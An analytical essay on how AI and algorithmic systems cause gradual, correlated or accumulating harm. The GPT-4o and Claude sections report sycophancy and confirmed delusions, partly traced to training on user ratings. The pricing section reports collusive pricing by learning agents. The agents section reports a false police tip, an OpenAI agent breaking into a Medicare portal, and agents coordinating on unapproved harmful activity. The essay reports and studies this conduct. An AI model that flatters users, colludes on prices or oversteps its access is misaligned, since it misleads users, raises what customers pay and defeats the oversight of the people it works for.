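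The results conflict less than they first seem to. The Meta experiment switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years, and on X, switching it off had no effect either. Facebook's chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile content, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect.

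Other differences could matter too. Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its normal ranking may have been worse than the one in the experiment. People who choose a chronological feed may also be unusually easy or hard to persuade. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but couldn't adjust for personality.

These experiments also can't detect effects that reach every user. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, everyone sees angrier posts, including the people with chronological feeds, and an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds won't reveal that. Feeds probably shift opinions slightly over a few weeks, and nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over ten years. The evidence falls far short of supporting Russell's claim that click-maximising feeds helped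 to revive fascism, but these experiments couldn't have ruled it out.

### Facebook in Myanmar

People who believe feeds can contribute to mass killing usually point to Myanmar. In August 2017 the army there began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission said that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative, and called for the country's top generals to be investigated for genocide.

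The mission found that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users regarded it as the internet. The mission also called the company's response slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing reported posts. BSR, a consultancy Facebook had hired, concluded in 2018 that the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

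Nobody knows how much violence the posts caused. The mission's chairman told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", but the mission was more cautious in its report that August. It called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. BSR also said the connection between posts and offline harm was not fully understood.

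The claim that Facebook's ranking spread the hatred is still an allegation. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the company's engagement-based systems had amplified anti-Rohingya posts, and Rohingya refugees had made a similar claim in a $150 billion lawsuit the year before. The Twitter evidence makes this plausible. To test it, researchers would need to know how many people saw such posts because of the ranking and how many because they followed the accounts, and Facebook has not published that data.

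Some of the harm was deliberate. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a covert military propaganda operation on Facebook. That operation would probably have done damage in a chronological feed too. Facebook's part looks more like neglect, since local groups had warned the company for years and it still employed very few people who could read the language of the posts. In Critch and Russell's terms, Facebook's conduct is probably closest to wilful indifference.

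### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

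The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

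Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the company judged such trials by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which gave an advantage to a model trained partly to earn good ratings. Goodhart's law therefore applied to the test as well as the training. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

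OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within days because it was so blatant. If the model had been only slightly too agreeable, its good ratings might have kept it in service for much longer. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when users' ratings are good.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. Participants received advice on personal conflicts, including real ones from their own lives, from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The sycophantic advice made them less willing to repair the conflict. It was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the effect.

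Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher, trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from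 it as from friends and family.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, which means a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others or make them feel worse in general.

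This evidence is limited because the satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure and the researchers chose topics where agreement was likely to be bad advice. They also instructed an older model to be sycophantic, so a typical chatbot in 2026 may have less effect.

Even a small average effect could matter if it lasted and applied to everyone. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.2 standard deviations. The share of people at least two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, or by 13 million people per billion users. But three weeks of data can't show whether the effect would last, and it may be much larger for some people than for others.

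Giving people a choice of chatbot doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Li and colleagues report that the updated analysis found no significant effect of these assignments on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers didn't control how much anyone used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

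### Rare harms in a very large number of conversations

Experiments like these give little evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. To find out, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from Anthropic's own data, without people reading the originals. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and the model checked whether each could distort the user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them.

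The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. The study also counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of a false belief, and others regretted sending messages that Claude had written. The table applies the study's rates to a billion people, assuming each has one conversation a day.

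| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 760,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 480,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 180,000 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% | about 3 million |

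The first row would add up to about 277 million conversations a year. These could come from the same 760,000 people every day, or from up to 277 million people once each. The number of people is presumably somewhere in between, since a person with a fixed delusion is likely to bring it up again. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the number because they analysed each conversation separately.

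The rates are also uncertain. In a check, more than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is accurate enough to show broad trends but not to count very rare cases. If the AI wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Police face the same base-rate problem when they scan a crowd. But the study could detect actual harm only when the user revealed it in the same conversation, so it probably missed many cases. Other companies' chatbots may also have quite different rates. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where these problems were rare, while roughly 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for harm.

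In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had acted on advice and regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but they may miss harm that users haven't, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the help.

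Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but it may fail to correct it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't much change how often the replies were harmful.

Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic more often when users disputed its first answer. Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in conversations about relationships. Other things changed between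 the two models, so the new examples may account for only part of the improvement.

### Harm that no single reply reveals

Suppose Anna falls out with a colleague and asks a chatbot whether the colleague can be trusted. The chatbot sympathises and gives a plausible reason to be careful. A safety reviewer would find nothing wrong with that reply. But if Anna returns after each new disagreement and gets similar answers, shaped by the explanations she has already accepted, she may gradually stop trusting anyone at work.

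Li and colleagues argue that safety testing tends to miss such cases because testers look for dangerous individual replies or dramatic catastrophes, a problem they call "trajectory neglect". They say a developer can't conclude from a sample of replies that a chatbot is safe to use every day for years. Their concern overlaps with accumulative existential risk, but they don't claim that these harms are as severe as a catastrophe.

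A slow loss of confidence is hard to study because, unlike a dangerous chatbot answer, it leaves no record that can be copied and inspected. Averages can also hide harm to some users. Li and colleagues cite a study of teenagers in which social media use was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others and little change for the rest.

Sharma and colleagues' data offer some support for the argument. When Claude reinforced a doubtful belief, the distortion usually grew during the conversation as the user built on each confirmation and asked for another. A reviewer who saw only one early reply could easily have accepted it. But when people asked for moral verdicts, most conversations stayed about as problematic as they were at the start.

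Li and colleagues also warn against treating repeated use as evidence of harm. People may use a chatbot every day because it helps them learn or manage a difficult job, and studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness for a while. Researchers therefore have to specify a harm in advance, such as losing touch with friends, and then show that the chatbot contributed to it. Li and colleagues use social media research to decide what to measure, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

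The main objection is that studies lasting months would be expensive and delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence should depend on the product's role, so a tool for a single task would need much less testing than a companion or personal adviser. That seems reasonable, though people can use a general-purpose chatbot as an adviser even if its developer doesn't market it as one.

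Privacy is a harder problem, because a company would have to keep and analyse some of Anna's most private conversations to notice that she has been growing more suspicious for six months. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, asking for consent and deleting the data promptly, because a safety system that builds psychological profiles of its users would create a new surveillance risk.

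## How many similar or interacting systems fail together

In a correlated failure, many systems fail at once because they share a model, supplier or data source, or because they react in the same way. Suppose Anna, a good applicant, applies to ten lenders for a loan, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, it is one in ten. An audit of any single lender would find the same error rate in both cases, even though the shared model's errors all fall on the same people.

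Lenders that use different models can still make the same mistakes if the models read the same data. Suppose ten lenders each use a different model, but all the models read the same credit file, and 5% of good applicants have a mistake in that file that makes every model reject them. If the other 95% face independent errors at a rate of about 5.3%, each lender still wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, but one in 20 is rejected by every lender.

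### Shared models in hiring

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm without a comparable disaster, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

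In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Suppose one candidate in a large pool is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking her first, and a shared algorithm has a 70% chance. If a recruiter or the algorithm doesn't rank her first, it places her far down the list. If both firms use their own recruiters, there is a 75% chance that one of them hires her, because the second recruiter may rank her first even if the first recruiter didn't. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 70%, because both firms hire from the same list, and if she is far down it, neither hires her.

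If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires her 35% of the time by using it too and 32.5% of the time by switching back to its own recruiter. Both firms therefore keep the algorithm, although each would have hired her 37.5% of the time if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that has this effect despite being more accurate than the recruiters, however accurate they are. A much more accurate algorithm would avoid the effect, and in this example one that found her more than 75% of the time would improve the overall result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another hiring model and concludes that monoculture in that model doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

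Real hiring data shows some of the pattern in the lending example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about four million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended them or didn't. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so ten independent decisions at that rate would reject only about 0.02% of people everywhere. That comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but the observed rate was also significantly above the researchers' more careful baseline.

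Few of these people had been assessed by exactly the same model twice. More often, their applications were linked because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. The data doesn't show which rejections were mistakes, and a weak candidate might fail with ten independent employers too. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, so each was suitable for some jobs by the supplier's own standards.

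Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a monoculture doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. When firms share an algorithm, someone whom the first firm narrowly rejects is also near the top of the next firm's list. This is a strong objection to claims that monoculture creates unemployment, though a shared algorithm could leave out the same ten people year after year. The objection is weaker for loans, because a lender that wrongly rejects an applicant may lend less overall.

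### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers to avoid a monoculture helps firms less if the suppliers' models fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

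Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used randomly chosen language models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have deserved to be rejected, since any employer should rank a poor CV low.

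A similar problem affects the multiple-choice results. Models may get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest exam questions. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method classes the affected questions as hard and hides the monoculture. They therefore couldn't tell whether the agreement came from difficult questions or shared blind spots. If a competent person would get those questions right, a human reviewer could catch errors that a second model would miss.

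Combining several similar models may improve a forecast only a little. If the errors of any two of n forecasters have correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as good as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared weaknesses, because even excellent forecasters all miss an event that nobody could have predicted.

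### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Systems can also fail together because they react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and quickly recovered much of the loss. That September, staff at the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a detailed account of the fall.

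Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2.32pm the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund manager's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions for long, so they soon began selling too. Between 2.41 and 2.44, the futures fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

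High-frequency programs then passed the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds the programs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the original program sell faster. Volume is normally a fair guide to how much selling a market can absorb, but much of this volume came from programs that were themselves unloading the contracts.

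At 28 seconds past 2.45, the futures exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms had stopped trading individual shares because the sudden price moves had triggered their safety limits. With so few real offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

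The official account started an argument about how much blame Waddell & Reed deserved. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, replied that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of the volume during its execution. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse.

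In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, in order to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the following year, but his orders may have contributed only a little to the 2010 flash crash. Sarao acted deliberately, but most of the trading programs involved were doing ordinary jobs, so the crash fits Critch and Russell's category of diffuse responsibility fairly well.

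### Trading halts and similar AI models

The five-second pause worked so well that regulators introduced longer ones. From June 2010 a pilot scheme halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The permanent system that replaced it blocks trades more than a set distance from a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit. Separate rules halt the whole stock market after the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close it for the day after a 20% fall. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the covid pandemic.

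A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening, but it doesn't change what their models will recommend afterwards. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. It also suggested that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the Bank and other authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach, and called for stress tests that simulate an AI-driven market shock.

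The Bank was describing a possible future, and some evidence points against it. In a 2025 study, two Federal Reserve economists repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information, though telling them to maximise profit could induce them to follow it. Even models that ignore the crowd can all sell at the same moment if they read the same news and interpret it in the same way.

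### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

Pricing programs can harm customers by settling on stable high prices. Suppose two shops that both charge a high price earn £50 a week each, but almost nothing in a price war. A shop that slightly undercuts the other gets nearly £100 for one week, but if its rival then starts a permanent price war, it earns almost nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value today, in pounds, of £1 next week. Keeping the price high is worth £50 / (1 − δ), which is at least £100 if δ is at least 0.5, so undercutting doesn't pay. The shops can keep prices high this way without an agreement if each expects the other to retaliate.

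Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn such a pattern. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price, given the prices both sellers last charged. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. Two of these programs, which could not communicate, typically earned profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

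These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, although a supplier could train the software in a simulation first. Other economists have argued that high prices in such experiments can result from programs exploring too little rather than from a clever strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs can get stuck at high prices forever even if they have no scheme for punishing a price cut. Customers pay more either way, but a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss these cases.

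Language models don't need this long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Sara Fish and colleagues tested them as pricing agents. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war.

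It is uncertain how well these results apply to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. It finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the two-shop example, keeping the price high is worth only about £83 to a shop with a δ of 0.4, so that shop will undercut its rival to get nearly £100. Real sellers also differ in their costs and in what they know about each other. But if many buy the same pricing model, they become more like the identical agents in the experiments, so monoculture could make collusion easier.

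The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins only where a station had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

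*Learning to Charge More* explains that such pricing is generally lawful in the United States, because illegal collusion requires an agreement. Prosecutors could act against poster sellers on Amazon who had agreed on prices and programmed their software to charge those prices. They would have a much harder case against two shops whose programs had each learned separately to keep prices high.

### When AI agents do more than their task

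A pricing program can only change prices, but an AI agent with web access can affect organisations unrelated to its task. In 2026 this happened to a police force in Philadelphia and a government agency in Australia.

On 18 July, Anthropic was using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

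The Australian case was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs.

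OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident only after nine days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

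The direct damage was small in both cases. The delays are more worrying, because for nearly three months neither the police nor the Medicare agency knew that anything had happened. An agent that had sent a convincing tip or altered the health statistics could have misled people for just as long.

Copies of a model can also fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part. If the agents are nearly identical, whatever makes one go along with a harmful plan is likely to affect the rest.

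### Are such accidents normal?

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a general explanation of accidents like the 2010 crash. He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody expects or understands at the time. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. He thought that serious accidents will sometimes happen in a system with both properties, however careful people are. He called them normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

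Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

The 2010 crash fits this theory well, because programs in linked markets reacted to one another faster than people could follow. The Medicare breach involved an unexpected connection but not tight coupling, and nothing else failed as a result. The theory doesn't explain the ten lenders, which share a fault but never interact, so slowing them down would not help Anna get a loan.

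Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, crews launched and landed planes seconds apart on a crowded deck. They trained constantly, had several people check the same thing, and let even a junior sailor stop a landing. These studies of "high-reliability organisations" suggest that good management can make complex, tightly coupled systems much safer than Perrow expected.

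The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the Berkeley approach would predict. In one, an alarm system meant to protect the weapons created a new danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed planes before an officer stopped them.

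One weakness of Perrow's theory is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so people can too easily call a system complex after it has failed. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that few accidents fit the theory, and that even Three Mile Island followed warnings that managers should have acted on. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier.

AI companies would find it difficult to copy the way an aircraft carrier's crew works. The crew can see most mistakes immediately and has decades of experience with similar equipment, while AI developers replace their models every few months and took weeks to notice what their agents had done. Faster detection seems achievable, though, and would help whether or not Perrow was right that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

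### What slack and variety cost

Loosening the coupling between systems means accepting delays. A trading halt stops a panic, but it also keeps people who urgently need to sell from selling. On 24 August 2015, the rules introduced after the 2010 crash caused nearly 1,300 halts. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Requiring approval before an AI agent submits a form would prevent some false tips but remove much of the reason for using an agent.

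Diversity costs money, since a buyer may pay for several models instead of one, and it may help less than buyers expect. Tieman and Markou found that groups of five language models chosen to be as different as possible gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test of AI-written software in which voting among five models brought less than half the improvement it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single shared algorithm can also be easier to inspect and correct.

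Variety can also mean using worse models. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did. Suppose the ten lenders replaced their shared model with ten independent ones that each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants instead of 10%. The chance that all ten reject Anna would fall from one in ten to about one in ten million, but each lender would make twice as many of these mistakes. Borrowers would probably still benefit, because they need only one lender to approve them. The same change would be bad for patients if ten hospitals made it to the models that read their scans, because most patients go to only one hospital.

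## Whether ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe

Share prices recovered quickly from the 2010 flash crash, partly because the exchanges, the power supply and the government were still working. A country with frequent blackouts, overwhelmed hospitals and a public that no longer believed official announcements would find it harder to recover from any shock. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, through many changes that people could survive one at a time.

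A long list of serious harms isn't enough to show this, because the damage also has to be permanent.

### A collapse that builds up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual account of AI catastrophe "decisive". In that account a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, which builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society over time. Her argument runs roughly like this:

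1. AI causes many separate disruptions, none of which threatens humanity's existence by itself.
2. Modern societies depend on connected systems, so disruptions spread and make one another worse.
3. As the damage builds up, these systems become less able to correct themselves.
4. Once they are weak enough, a modest shock can start a collapse that nobody can reverse.
5. Therefore AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any superintelligent machine.

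Climate change is a similar case, since each emission does almost no harm but the total may do irreversible harm.

Kasirzadeh takes the stages of such a collapse from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The first stage is a perturbation, a disturbance in one system. In the second, propagation, the disturbance spreads to other systems that depend on that one. In the third, a cascade, the effects grow as they spread, because other systems build on a false output or because the effects return to where they began and repeat the cycle. In the last, a transition, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under rising pressure.

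The flash crash is a small example. One fund's large order was the perturbation, and the trading programs' reactions to one another were the cascade. But the crash lasted only minutes, so it is no evidence for the part of the argument in which years of damage leave a society unable to recover.

### The imagined crisis of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow build-up of harms with a thought experiment set in 2040. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

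Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Governments watch people more, people resist, and governments respond by watching them even more closely. Many citizens keep their opinions to themselves because they think someone might be listening, and trust in institutions falls.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the unstable conditions. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

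In this story, surveillance helps to explain why people don't trust the governments that have to deal with the blackout, though it doesn't cause the blackout itself. This explanation is not very convincing, because surveillance can also help a government survive unrest, as it seems to have done in China. More surveillance might make a collapse less likely and a lasting tyranny more likely.

The trigger is a bigger problem for the story. Kasirzadeh argues that a weakened society could collapse after a modest shock, but a blackout across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. The attack is also deliberate, which makes the trigger a case of misuse rather than an ordinary system working as intended.

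### Harms that make one another worse

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, relies less on a single story. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and Bales makes three claims about how AI could lead to one:

1. AI will cause several different harms.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
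3. The combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe, or amount to one.

Bales tries to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA investigates the ways a space mission could fail, but not that it is likely.

Bales assumes three things about the coming decades. The first is that many governments and companies continue to share power, so that none can ignore all the others. The second is that change is fast, but slow enough for people to respond with the help of AI tools. The third is that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, like those of the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, which exclude the usual takeover scenarios. They describe only the starting point, so the harms could still concentrate power later.

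Bales's list of harms includes surveillance, accidents, unemployment and inequality, along with deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The main reason to expect these harms to interact is that some reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. A run of emergencies uses up staff and money, as covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated neighbourhoods, so they may have little reason to fix public problems. Disinformation can stop everyone else from agreeing on what those problems are.

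Suppose a country can deal with 100 serious incidents a month. Cyberattacks cause 60 a month, and accidents with AI systems cause another 60. If the country had only one of these problems, it would clear every incident and suffer no lasting damage. With both, 20 incidents are left over each month, and the backlog after a year is 240.

Now suppose that the backlog reduces the number of incidents the country can handle, as when a hospital without working computers treats fewer patients. If every 100 unresolved incidents lower the number it can handle each month by 10, the backlog after a year is about 428. After 19 months the country can't handle any incidents at all.

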